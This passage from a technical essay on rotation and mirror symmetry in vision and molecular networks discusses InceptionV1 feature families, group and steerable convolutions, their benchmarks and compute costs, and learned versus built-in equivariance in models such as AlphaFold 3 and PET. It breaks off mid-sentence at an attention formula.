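Mirroring gives a group of only two members, so it can at most halve the work of reading a circuit. The simplest example in InceptionV1 is a pair of neurons that detect a person beside an animal, one with the person on the left and the other with the person on the right. Human detectors excite each neuron on its human side and inhibit it on the other, and dog detectors mostly do the opposite. This is the invariant-to-equivariant pattern with a flip instead of a rotation.

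In a longer circuit that recognises dog heads, *Zoom In* traces two pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, with corresponding neurons at each step. The pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them, and both finally excite neurons that respond to heads facing either way. If two successive layers each have one neuron for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, four kernels connect them. A reader needs only two of these, one between neurons for the same direction and one between neurons for opposite directions.

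At the last step, the kernels from the two pathways are mirror images. Left-facing heads excite the final neuron in a region extending from the centre to one side, and right-facing heads in a region extending to the other, so the snouts end up at the same point. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have achieved invariance much more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

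Olah's lecture slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) report that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks causes animals facing right to be misclassified, which supports this reading. By symmetry, removing the mirror-image detector should cause animals facing left to be misclassified. However, eyes, snouts and other parts also influence the later head detectors directly, not only through the two pathways.

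### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Rotating a kernel doesn't help if one has misunderstood it. A demanding test of that understanding is to write the weights by hand and see whether the result works. Cammarata, Olah and others did this for the curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*.

"Curve Circuits" describes a circuit of around 50,000 weights as a short sequence of neuron families, each consisting of approximately rotated copies of one neuron. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. These then combine into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each step, the kernels have positive weights along the tangent of the shape that the next family detects.

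One author then set the weights of an empty network without looking at the learned ones. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Symmetry presumably helped keep the program small, because a loop over angles can produce a whole family from one kernel.

The hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but they did not handle changes in colour and texture the way the learned ones do.

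*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the close resemblance as a sign that the analysis reflects the actual organisation of the circuit. This seems right for how the circuit detects shape, because someone who had misread the kernels would probably not have produced working curve detectors. But a successful reconstruction shows only that the weights in the description are enough to detect drawn curves. Weights that the description leaves out may still matter for photographs. *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role nobody understands, and the trouble with colour and texture suggests that some of them are useful.

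Networks without convolution can also build curves from lines. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the inputs of a curve feature in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them instead of sliding filters across the image. Line features combine into a curve feature, which combines with more lines into a more complex feature for the upper half of a curve. The paper describes the circuit as mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1. The circuit covers only one orientation, so it supports the account of how lines become curves but not the claim that the weights repeat at other angles.

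### What a reader of templates can miss

Olah and colleagues compare their work to reverse engineering a computer program. When a compiler translates a program into machine code, it often copies a short function into every place that uses it, which is called inlining. A reader who recognises the repeated instructions as copies needs to understand them only once. The comparison also holds for the drawbacks. Compilers often adapt each copy to its surroundings, and a reader who assumes the copies are identical will miss the changes.

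Someone has to find the families before any of this helps, and Olah and colleagues did so by hand. Later researchers have tried to automate the search. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family. *Curve Detectors* reports that the team expected to understand it in a week but spent months, and that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance while the details take most of the time.

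According to Olah's slides, by mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Rotated families are most common in those layers, so the figures fit the idea that symmetry speeds up the work. But early features are also simpler, and fewer early neurons respond to several unrelated things, which would produce the same difference even if symmetry didn't help.

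The published circuits are also unusually tidy, so symmetry presumably saves less reading in an average circuit. Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the colour detectors for their straightforward connections. Other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

A reader who relies on the template could easily miss an exception among the inputs to the high-low frequency detectors. Neuron 181 of conv2d2 responds to contrasts between textures and already has spatial structure, so it doesn't belong among the template's invariant inputs. Its weights to one of the detectors resemble those of the fine-texture group, perhaps with a slight positive bias, and lack the solid positive stripe down the middle that its structure would lead one to expect. The exception turned out to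 be mild, but Schubert and colleagues could learn this only by looking at that kernel.

Whatever is not understood about the template is also not understood about its copies. Curve detectors respond to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They found it in curve detectors from many models and list several possible causes. For example, the detectors may respond to these lines because wheels and clock faces have them, or the response may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector. No explanation is clearly better supported than the others, so combing remains unexplained in all ten neurons.

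After reading one kernel, a researcher can easily catch some exceptions by rotating it to predict the others and subtracting the predictions from the actual weights. The pixel grid makes small differences unavoidable, so only the larger ones are worth inspecting. This check covers only neurons already placed in the family, so it would not have revealed the additional curve features that Gorton found.

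## The case for building symmetries in

Using templates in an ordinary network requires finding each feature family by hand and then checking its members for exceptions. If the designer ties the weights so that every feature comes with exact rotated copies, the architecture determines the families and there are no exceptions to check for. Olah and colleagues hope that the right equivariant architecture could make early vision another ten times simpler to understand. Interpretability is a fairly new argument for building symmetries in. The older arguments, which start from convolution, concern data and parameters.

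### One step beyond convolution

Convolution already spares a network from learning shifted copies of each feature. Olah and colleagues say it massively increases statistical efficiency, which is how much a network learns from a given number of examples, and call it a cornerstone of deep learning for vision. The network still has to learn rotated, rescaled and recoloured copies.

If a network learns four filters that are quarter-turns of one another, it uses four filters' worth of weights for one pattern. It also learns each filter from only some of the edges in its training images, an inefficiency that Bergstra and colleagues demonstrated in sparse coding. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) says that networks with rotational symmetry built in have a clear advantage because they need not learn separate filters for edges and curves at each orientation.

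Learned copies can also make a network's internal codes redundant. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) examines VoxMol, a network without built-in rotation symmetry that encodes molecules and reconstructs them. After training on rotated examples, VoxMol reconstructs a molecule correctly at any angle, but its codes for that molecule differ considerably from one angle to another. A network with the symmetry built in gives identical codes. The paper suggests that the redundancy may require a larger network and could interfere with tasks that use the codes, such as predicting a molecule's properties.

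Built-in symmetry also helps a network handle inputs that are missing from its training data. *Holographic-(V)AE* (2022) describes a rotation-equivariant network that encodes images of digits drawn on a sphere. The network performed equally well on rotated digits whether it was trained on rotated digits or only on unrotated ones.

### A group convolution, layer by layer

Cohen and Welling introduced group convolution in 2016. Take their version for quarter-turns. The first layer stores one learned filter, say the edge filter R from the earlier example, and applies it in all four orientations. Nine learned weights thus produce four maps, those of R, U, L and D. If g is a combination of a shift and a quarter-turn, the response at g is

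[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where f is the image, ψ is the filter and y runs over the pixels. (A colour image adds a sum over its channels.) When g is only a shift, g⁻¹y is the pixel's position relative to the filter, and the formula describes ordinary convolution.

The next layer receives four maps for every feature, so each of its filters needs four kernels. It is easy to make a mistake here, because turning the image turns each map and also moves it to another slot. Olah and colleagues mention conversations in 2012 in which people at whiteboards repeatedly got the interaction of rotated and shifted features wrong. Group convolution gives the right answer with a small change to the formula:

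[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

Now h runs over every combination of position and orientation in the layer before. The weight depends only on g⁻¹h, which is the position and orientation of h relative to g. If k0, k1, k2 and k3 are the learned kernels and T turns a kernel by 90°, the connections from one feature's four maps to another's are these:

| | from 0° | from 90° | from 180° | from 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
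| to 0° | k0 | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| to 90° | T k3 | T k0 | T k1 | T k2 |
| to 180° | T² k2 | T² k3 | T² k0 | T² k1 |
| to 270° | T³ k1 | T³ k2 | T³ k3 | T³ k0 |

This is the pattern of w1, w2, w3 and w4 that InceptionV1's curve detectors approximately follow, with the kernel rotations written out. With 3 × 3 kernels, the table needs 36 learned weights instead of 144. Such a filter detects an arrangement of simpler features, for example one edge above a perpendicular one, however the whole arrangement is rotated.

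Setting negative responses to zero preserves the symmetry because it acts on each number separately. If the layer adds a constant to its responses, it must add the same one to all four maps of a feature, and batch normalisation must rescale the four maps together.

After the last group convolution, the network pools over rotations by taking the largest of the four responses at each position. This leaves one map per feature, which rotates with the image but no longer depends on the feature's orientation. A classifier then also combines the positions, so its answer is invariant to rotation. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) points out that a segmentation network, which marks regions of an image, should keep the map because the marks should rotate with the image.

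### The cost in memory and computation

An ordinary layer with K input maps, K output maps and 3 × 3 filters has 9K² weights. A group convolution for quarter-turns with K features has four times as many, 36K², because each filter has four kernels per input feature. Cohen and Welling therefore halve the number of features, which brings the weights back to 9K². The layer still has 4 × K/2 = 2K maps on each side, so it needs twice the memory for activations. It also needs four times the multiplications, because a kernel connects each of the 2K input maps to each of the 2K output maps.

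*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (Lengyel and van Gemert, 2021) compares two small networks with about 25,000 weights each. The ordinary network performs 2.98 million multiplications per image, and the one with quarter-turn symmetry built in performs 11.67 million. Adding mirror flips makes a group of eight transformations, so a network with the same number of weights would need about eight times as many multiplications as the ordinary one.

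Cohen and Welling nevertheless describe the computational overhead as negligible. This is correct for a group convolution and an ordinary convolution with the same number of maps, because rotating a small filter takes almost no computation. But their experiments compare networks with the same number of weights, and for that comparison the description is misleading. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) consider the equal-weight comparison fair in terms of learning theory, because both networks can store the same amount of information. They report, however, that several later works found it unfair in terms of computation.

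### Rotated digits and small photographs

Cohen and Welling first tested their layers on rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits turned by random angles, with 12,000 images for training and validation and 50,000 for testing. Their baseline, an ordinary network with seven convolutional layers, had an error rate of 5.03%. Replacing its convolutions with group convolutions for quarter-turns reduced the error rate to 2.28%, compared with 3.98% for the best earlier method. Lengyel and van Gemert later repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, 5.20% for the baseline and 2.23% with group convolutions.

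A third network, which pooled over rotations after every layer instead of only at the end, had an error rate of 3.21%. This supports the argument against making features invariant too early.

Rotated digits are an easy case for built-in symmetry because the dataset's makers put the symmetry there. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is a harder case because its objects usually stand upright. Cohen and Welling tested two network designs on it, keeping the number of weights roughly equal across versions of each design. For data augmentation, they used horizontal flips and small shifts.

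| Network | Symmetry built in besides shifts | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | none | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| All-CNN | quarter-turns | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| All-CNN | quarter-turns and mirroring | 7.59% | 7.04% |
| ResNet44 | none | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| ResNet44 | quarter-turns and mirroring | 6.46% | 4.94% |

Photographs have mirror symmetry, so it makes sense that building it into a network helps. For ResNet44, the advantage shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.7 once data augmentation includes flips. But building in quarter-turns alone also helped All-CNN, with and without augmentation. One plausible reason is that edges and curves lie at every angle even when objects are upright, which would fit the many families of rotated features in the early layers of InceptionV1.

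Lengyel and van Gemert could not reproduce the ResNet44 results, so the absolute figures are somewhat uncertain. Without augmentation, they got error rates of 13.10% for the ordinary network and 8.06% for the equivariant one. With augmentation, they got 7.66% and 5.78%. The equivariant network still did better in both comparisons, by a wider margin than in the original. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, independently reported better performance from smaller models on three datasets, though all three had rotational symmetry.

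### How much a symmetry is worth

Experiments like these don't establish whether the symmetry itself caused the improvement. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves that, in a simple setting, building in the symmetry improves generalisation, and calculates by how much.

They begin by averaging. Given any function f, one can apply it to every transformed version of an input and take the mean of the answers. The result, f̄, is invariant, and the remainder f⊥ = f − f̄ measures how far f is from being invariant. Suppose that the true answer is invariant, that every transformed version of an input is equally likely, and that the noise in the labels has mean zero and doesn't depend on the input. Then

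error(f) − error(f̄) = mean of f⊥(x)²,

where error means the average squared error on new data. For example, let the right answer be 2 for some image at every angle, and let a network answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 for its four quarter-turns. The squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.5. The averaged network answers 2.5 each time, so its squared error is 0.25. The remainders are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean of their squares is 1.25, exactly the difference. A departure from the symmetry can therefore only add to the error.

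To find out how large the departure typically is, Elesedy and Zaidi turn to linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers, the true rule is itself linear and invariant, and least squares fits the weights to n examples. When n is greater than d + 1, averaging improves the expected error by

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and dim A is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. Applying this to inputs arranged as a 10 × 10 image, so that d = 100, gives the following values:

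| Symmetry of the task | dim A | Gain with 201 examples | Gain with 1,101 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirroring | 50 | 0.50 σ² | 0.050 σ² |
| quarter-turns | 75 | 0.75 σ² | 0.075 σ² |
| shifts with wrap-around | 99 | 0.99 σ² | 0.099 σ² |

Under quarter-turns, for instance, the hundred weights fall into 25 sets of four equal weights, which leaves 25 free and rules out 75 directions. Larger symmetries give a larger gain, and the gain shrinks as the amount of data grows. When there are fewer examples than inputs, a different formula applies, and the gain is positive even without noise.

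The theorem covers linear models on symmetric data, not deep networks on upright photographs. The averaging result is more general and holds for any function f, including a trained network. But it does not show that the symmetry has to be in the architecture, because one can also train an unconstrained network and average its answers over all four orientations of each new image. This takes four times as much computation per image.

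Elesedy and Zaidi also criticise earlier theory for not ruling out that ordinary training favours nearly symmetric solutions anyway, but their own result about averaging doesn't rule this out either. If training already makes f⊥ small, building in symmetry can improve accuracy only a little, and natural equivariance suggests that training does this at least partly.

### If networks learn the symmetry anyway

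Bökman and colleagues accept that networks learn much of the symmetry by themselves, and argue that "we might as well hard-code it" for this reason. They expect this to reduce computation. The saving depends on storing the copies differently from the quarter-turn example, where computation increased fourfold.

Group convolution needs more computation as the number of copies of each filter grows, so a network with 36 rotations would need a great deal. *Steerable CNNs* (2016) proposes a more general framework, built on filters whose transformed versions are all weighted sums of a few basic ones. The edge filters described earlier are an example, since a horizontal and a vertical filter can be combined to produce the edge filter at any angle. The network then stores two responses instead of 36. When the image rotates, these two numbers change like the coordinates of a rotating arrow. The layer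 is still equivariant, but rotating the image now multiplies the responses by a small matrix instead of permuting them.

For mirroring, the arithmetic is simple. Let l and r be the activations of a neuron for left-facing dog heads and its mirror image for right-facing ones, and let a similar pair follow in the next layer. By symmetry, there are only two different weights, p between neurons for the same direction and q between neurons for opposite directions:

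l′ = p·l + q·r
r′ = q·l + p·r

This takes four multiplications. If the network stores the sum s = l + r and the difference d = l − r instead, the same step becomes

s′ = (p + q)·s
d′ = (p − q)·d

and takes two. Mirroring the image leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of d. No weight can connect d to s′, because s′ would then change when the image is mirrored. In a full layer, half the entries of the weight matrix are zero for this reason, so the layer needs half the multiplications of an ordinary layer of the same width. (The network briefly converts back to l and r for the activation function, which costs little.) Earlier steerable networks missed this saving because they ran on ordinary convolution software.

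Bökman and colleagues then argue that the restriction barely limits the network. Suppose that mirroring the image multiplies a trained layer's activations by some matrix A. Mirroring twice restores the image, so A² must be the identity. By linear algebra, we can then choose coordinates for the layer in which each feature either stays the same or changes sign when the image is mirrored. The trained layer therefore already has the form that the architecture would impose.

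The argument holds only to the extent that the layer matches A, and in trained networks the match is approximate. A designer also has to decide in advance how many features of each kind to provide. Bökman and colleagues use equal numbers but acknowledge that this may not be the best choice, because two of them had earlier found that networks trained to classify often learn more invariant features than sign-changing ones. They also say that training recipes developed for ordinary layers may not suit equivariant ones.

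Tied layers may also exclude more functions than they should. Ideally they would rule out only functions that break the symmetry, but some equivariant designs also fail to distinguish inputs that are not transformed copies of each other. Certain graph networks are the standard example. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of equivariant networks, enough depth or suitable final layers will remove every restriction except these failures to distinguish inputs. It also cites proofs that even shallow networks can approximate any equivariant function if each hidden feature has one copy for each transformation. This is impractical for large groups but practical for quarter-turns, which need only four copies.

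### Half the units in sixteen rotations

If trained networks come close to what an equivariant architecture enforces, an equivariant network should learn much the same features as an ordinary one. Olah and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a network loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of sixteen rotated copies, 22.5° apart, and the other half to be invariant to rotation.

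They then compared the layer mixed3b in the two networks and found that many of the large rotated families of InceptionV1 had reappeared. They name four:

- curve detectors;
- boundary detectors, which combine several cues to find the edge of an object at a particular angle;
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out;
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur that parts in a particular way.

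Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. They study features by looking at them and judging what they are, and they write that researchers who work this way should always worry about fooling themselves. If selective looking had produced the families in InceptionV1, there would be little reason to expect the same ones in a network with different constraints.

The architecture forces the rotated copies to exist, so they are not evidence that the new network resembles InceptionV1. The network could, however, have learned different templates. Curve detectors are weak confirmation because they appear in nearly every closely examined vision model. Divots and fur partings are more specific, so finding them again is stronger evidence. But the same researchers judged the resemblance by eye, and they do not say how many of InceptionV1's families were missing from the new network.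 They did publish its full set of features, so others can check.

Olah and colleagues report that the network had "abysmal test accuracy", without giving a figure, and say they put no effort into tuning it. The lack of tuning may well be the whole reason. The constraint could also have contributed, because rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers of InceptionV1, and a network that must keep sixteen copies of half its features may lack room for others. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. It shows that an equivariant network can learn familiar features in one of its earlier layers, but not whether an equivariant network with competitive accuracy would learn them too.

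It is also worth calculating how much reading such a design would save. If a layer with 480 neurons, the size of mixed3b, had this split, it would contain 240 / 16 = 15 rotated templates and 240 invariant neurons. A reader would have 255 features to understand instead of 480, slightly more than half. The connections between two such layers would shrink further:

| Connection | Kernels | Distinct kernels |
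|---|---|---|
| rotated to rotated | 57,600 | 3,600 |
| rotated to invariant | 57,600 | 3,600 |
| invariant to rotated | 57,600 | 3,600 |
| invariant to invariant | 57,600 | 57,600 |
| total | 230,400 | 68,400 |

This is a factor of 3.4. Reaching the hoped-for factor of ten would require a much larger share of the neurons to belong to families, or an architecture that includes other symmetries such as hue. Olah and colleagues limit their hope to early vision, where they believe most features belong to such families. They also suggest that the symmetries found in trained networks could help designers choose which ones to impose at which depth.

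### Reading networks with built-in symmetry

Later work on the internals of equivariant networks partly supports this hope, but also shows that built-in copies create their own difficulties.

Lengyel and van Gemert looked at the filters that group convolutions learn. The kernels k0, k1, k2 and k3 in the table above can differ completely, but after training on rotated digits they were often close to multiples of a single kernel. A principal component analysis, which finds the one pattern that best accounts for a set of kernels, confirmed this. In many cases one pattern accounted for a substantial part of the variation, and its share rose during training.

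They explain this with a chain of causes that starts with a filter that looks the same after a quarter-turn, such as a round blob. Its four maps are identical. The kernels that read these maps in the next layer therefore receive identical training signals, and if they start out the same they stay the same. An edge filter produces a similar effect with the sign reversed. As in the example of R, U, L and D, its maps at 0° and 180° are negatives of each other, so the kernels that read them tend to become negatives too. (Setting negative responses to zero makes both effects less exact.)

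One kernel and four numbers can often stand in for four kernels, which makes the network easier to interpret but also means that it stores redundant copies. Lengyel and van Gemert built this substitution into the network and also shared each kernel across input features. This reduced the weights for rotated digits from 24,810 to 3,420, but raised the error from 2.23% to 2.88%. When they used the saved weights to widen the network, the error fell to 1.74%.

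Internal codes in an equivariant network can be hard to compare. If the network encodes an object and a rotated copy of it, the two codes differ by the matching operation g, so the distance between them can be large even though the object is the same. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, show that ignoring this leads to worse results when people use the codes for other tasks. They recommend first projecting the codes onto something invariant. For a model that generates molecules and is equivariant to the order in which the atoms are listed, they found a projection that loses no information. For a rotation-equivariant network, they used random invariant projections, which retain much of the information. The same ambiguity arises in ordinary networks that learn a symmetry through augmentation, but it is easier to remove when the symmetry is built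 in, because g is known exactly.

*Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials Using Engineered Latent Space Distances* (2024) plots in two dimensions the latent representations of atoms from Equiformer V2, an equivariant network for atomic structures. The atoms cluster clearly by chemical element when the plot uses only the invariant part of each representation. Using the whole representation makes the plot much noisier, and copper, palladium and platinum merge into one cluster.

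Inspecting a trained network may also show that it does not use some of the structure its designer provided. *Deconstructing Equivariant Representations in Molecular Systems* (Lee et al., 2024) studied equivariant networks that predict a single number for a molecule. Some of their features stay the same when the molecule rotates, some turn with it like arrows, and others change in more complicated ways. The trained networks did not use many of the features of the last two kinds. Test results did not necessarily reveal this, and removing some of the unused features improved the predictions.

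## The case for letting networks learn symmetries from data

InceptionV1 learned its feature families from ordinary training on photographs, without any help from the architecture, so designers may not need to impose such symmetries. Training also put each kind of family in the layers where it was useful, whereas a designer would have had to know the right layers in advance. The features in some families, such as those for dog heads with long and short snouts, aren't related by a group of transformations, so no group convolution could supply them.

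Bökman and colleagues would hard-code the symmetry all the same, to save computation, so the disagreement is partly about what the constraint costs.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Much of the argument against building in symmetries goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook the hand-built ones. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. When the amount of computation is fixed, human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, however,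 far more computation becomes available, and methods complicated by human knowledge are often worse at using it.

Sutton lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that designers should not build in. Yet his own example of success in vision has one built in. He writes that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is a symmetry. A charitable reading is that designers should build in as little as possible, but this doesn't settle whether they should keep rotation symmetry, as they have kept convolution, or discard it, as they have discarded hand-made edge detectors. The historical examples don't settle it either, because most of the discarded knowledge was about how people play chess or pronounce words, which is much less exact than the fact that a molecule has the same energy however it is rotated.

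Sutton also says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. The early layers of InceptionV1 are some evidence against this, since a few templates describe many of their neurons and a person could write working curve detectors by hand. But the network learned those templates in training without anyone building them in, as Sutton would expect.

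### Molecular shapes without built-in rotation

Molecular modeling long seemed an exception to Sutton's rule, because networks with built-in rotation symmetry did very well at it. In *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) challenged this by predicting conformers, the stable three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take when its parts turn around its bonds. One earlier model, GeoDiff, used an equivariant network. Another, Torsional Diffusion, generated only the angles around the bonds and left the rest of the structure to rule-based chemistry software.

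Wang and colleagues removed the equivariant layers, the bond angles and the chemistry software. Their model uses a general-purpose variant of the transformer to generate three coordinates for every atom. In training, they add random noise to the coordinates of a known conformer, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new conformer, the model starts from random positions and removes the predicted noise step by step. The network distinguishes atoms by their chemical properties and by numbers that describe each atom's place in the pattern of bonds.

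They compared the models on GEOM-DRUGS, a dataset of 304,000 drug-like molecules with 44 atoms on average. Two conformers count as matching if the root-mean-square distance between their corresponding atoms is within 0.75 ångströms.

| Model | Known conformers that the model found | Generated conformers that match a known one |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDiff | 42.1% | 24.9% |
| Torsional Diffusion | 72.7% | 55.2% |
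| Wang and colleagues, 13 million parameters | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 64 million parameters | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 242 million parameters | 84.7% | 66.8% |

Even the smallest unconstrained model beat both earlier ones, and larger versions did better still, which is what Sutton's argument predicts.

However, these models may not have learned rotation symmetry, because Wang and colleagues trained them on the original data without rotating it. In a separate test on smaller molecules, they rotated the training conformers and left the validation set as it was. Applying the same rotation to every conformer made little difference, but giving each conformer its own fixed rotation made the results worse. This suggests that the simulations behind the dataset place molecules in similar orientations, and that the network had relied on those orientations. When each conformer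 got a new random rotation in every pass through the data, the model found slightly fewer of the known conformers, and a larger network recovered most of the difference. The evidence that scale can replace the constraint therefore comes from this last experiment, which is much smaller than the main comparison.

The task is also forgiving, because the input is a list of atoms and bonds, which has no orientation, and a conformer is equally correct at any angle. Wang and colleagues accept that equivariance is important for models that assign a probability to each conformer, because the probability must not depend on the conformer's orientation. They also expect that their approach may do worse when data are scarce.

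The comparison also cannot show that removing the symmetry caused the improvement. Torsional Diffusion produced nothing for 25 of 102 very large molecules because the chemistry software could not work out their local structure, a failure unrelated to equivariance. Isolating the effect of the constraint would require changing only the symmetry while keeping the network, its size and the data the same.

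### AlphaFold 3

The most prominent case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 3 as a notable example of the move from equivariant architectures to data augmentation, and lists several newer models for molecules and materials that take the same approach.

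AlphaFold 2 gave each amino acid its own frame of reference and described side chains by their bond angles. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026), AlphaFold 3 drops both and uses a transformer to remove noise directly from atomic coordinates. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology* likens this part of the system to the conformer model and says the new design abandons almost everything people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

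AlphaFold 3 changed so much at once that we can't tell what dropping equivariance contributed to its success. Part of the reason for the redesign also had little to do with symmetry, since frames and angles designed for amino acids don't fit arbitrary small molecules. AlphaFold 3 does show that a leading system can manage without built-in rotation symmetry, which many in the field would have doubted a few years earlier. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) cites it, with two other 2024 models, as evidence that unconstrained networks can outperform equivariant ones given the same compute. Supporting that claim requires comparisons between models that differ in little besides built-in equivariance.

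Data augmentation also relies on prior knowledge, so it is not purely learning from data. Someone who rotates every training example has already decided that rotation should not matter, just like the designer of a group convolution. But augmentation supplies this knowledge through the data, which leaves the network free to depart from it.

### How accurately a physical model learns rotation

Prediction accuracy doesn't reveal how well a model respects a symmetry. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured this with two quantities. The first is the equivariance error A. To calculate it for an input x, they rotate x in many ways, rotate each prediction back to the original orientation, and find how widely the results scatter:

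A² = mean of ‖f(g·x)‖² − ‖mean of g⁻¹·f(g·x)‖²

A is zero only if f is exactly equivariant for that input. The other quantity, B, splits the output of any layer into parts that change in different ways under rotation, and gives the size of each part. Take again the network that should answer 2 for an image at every angle but answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for its four quarter-turns:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean square |
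|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 |
| part that stays the same | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| part that changes sign after a half-turn | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| part that changes sign after a quarter-turn | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three parts add up to the answer, and their mean squares, which are the values of B, add up to 7.5. Since the output should be invariant, the last two parts are errors. Their mean squares add up to 1.25, which is A². For rotations in three dimensions, a number λ labels the parts. Those with λ = 0 stay the same, those with λ = 1 rotate like vectors, and those with higher λ change in more complicated ways. Each kind also comes in two versions that behave differently under reflection.

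Domina and colleagues applied both measures to the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which predicts the energy of a group of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in the material. Its inputs are the distances and directions between atoms, so invariance to shifts is built in, but the model has to learn rotational symmetry from randomly rotated examples. Across the test structures, the median ratio of equivariance error to total prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

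These shares overstate how much symmetry error contributes, because the squared errors add up under Elesedy and Zaidi's averaging result. A symmetry error of 31% accounts for about a tenth of the squared error (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Averaging the predictions over all orientations would therefore reduce the error in the forces by only about 5%, and the error in the energy by about half a percent. These are rough estimates, since the ratios are medians over single structures. Imposing exact symmetry on the finished model would thus improve it little, though a network with the symmetry built in from the start might still have learned more from the same data.

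PET learned its equivariance during training. For roughly the first 20 passes through the data, nearly all of its output was λ = 0, even for forces, which should rotate as vectors. The λ = 1 part of the forces then suddenly became dominant. The λ = 2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 of the 2,000 passes. Domina and colleagues also recalculated the network's last linear layer with a penalty on A. This improved most outputs only modestly, so augmentation had already achieved most of the possible gain. For the stress, the penalty could halve the equivariance error while adding less than 1% to the prediction error.

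The study's second model, PoLAr-MAE, classifies points along particle tracks in a liquid-argon detector. Rotating an event usually left the predicted classes unchanged. The exceptions were mostly fine structures that the model classified unreliably even without rotation.

### Targets that PET struggled to learn

PET had much more trouble with quantities that behave differently from energy or force. Domina and colleagues constructed one that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, and trained PET to predict it for 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a five-atom molecule. The error barely changed for about 120 passes through the data, then fell steeply. The delay occurs because the network can form such a quantity from its inputs only by combining at least three directions, and at first it has almost no features of this kind to strengthen.

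On a component of the electron density with λ = 8, PET made no progress in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting values close to zero. Its equivariance error A still fell, because zero is the same at every angle, so a low A means little unless the predictions are also accurate. Adding functions up to λ = 4 or λ = 8 to describe the direction from one atom to another let the network learn the target, but functions up to λ = 2 did not help.

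Domina and colleagues conclude that the evidence increasingly shows that built-in symmetry is unnecessary in physics, and they recommend adding only "the minimum required inductive biases", meaning built-in assumptions. But success in the λ = 8 case depended on the added functions, and choosing them required the kind of knowledge about rotations that Sutton would leave out. That knowledge went into the description of the inputs, while the layers stayed unconstrained.

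Transformers may also be better suited to some symmetries than to others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, given as sets of points, and varied the number of transformed copies of each shape. The transformer needed only a few copies for shifts and changes of scale, but more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that change angles, such as shears, were the hardest.

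For rotations, they trace this to the way a transformer compares points. Its attention mechanism gives each pair of points a score of the form

xᵢᵀ B xⱼ

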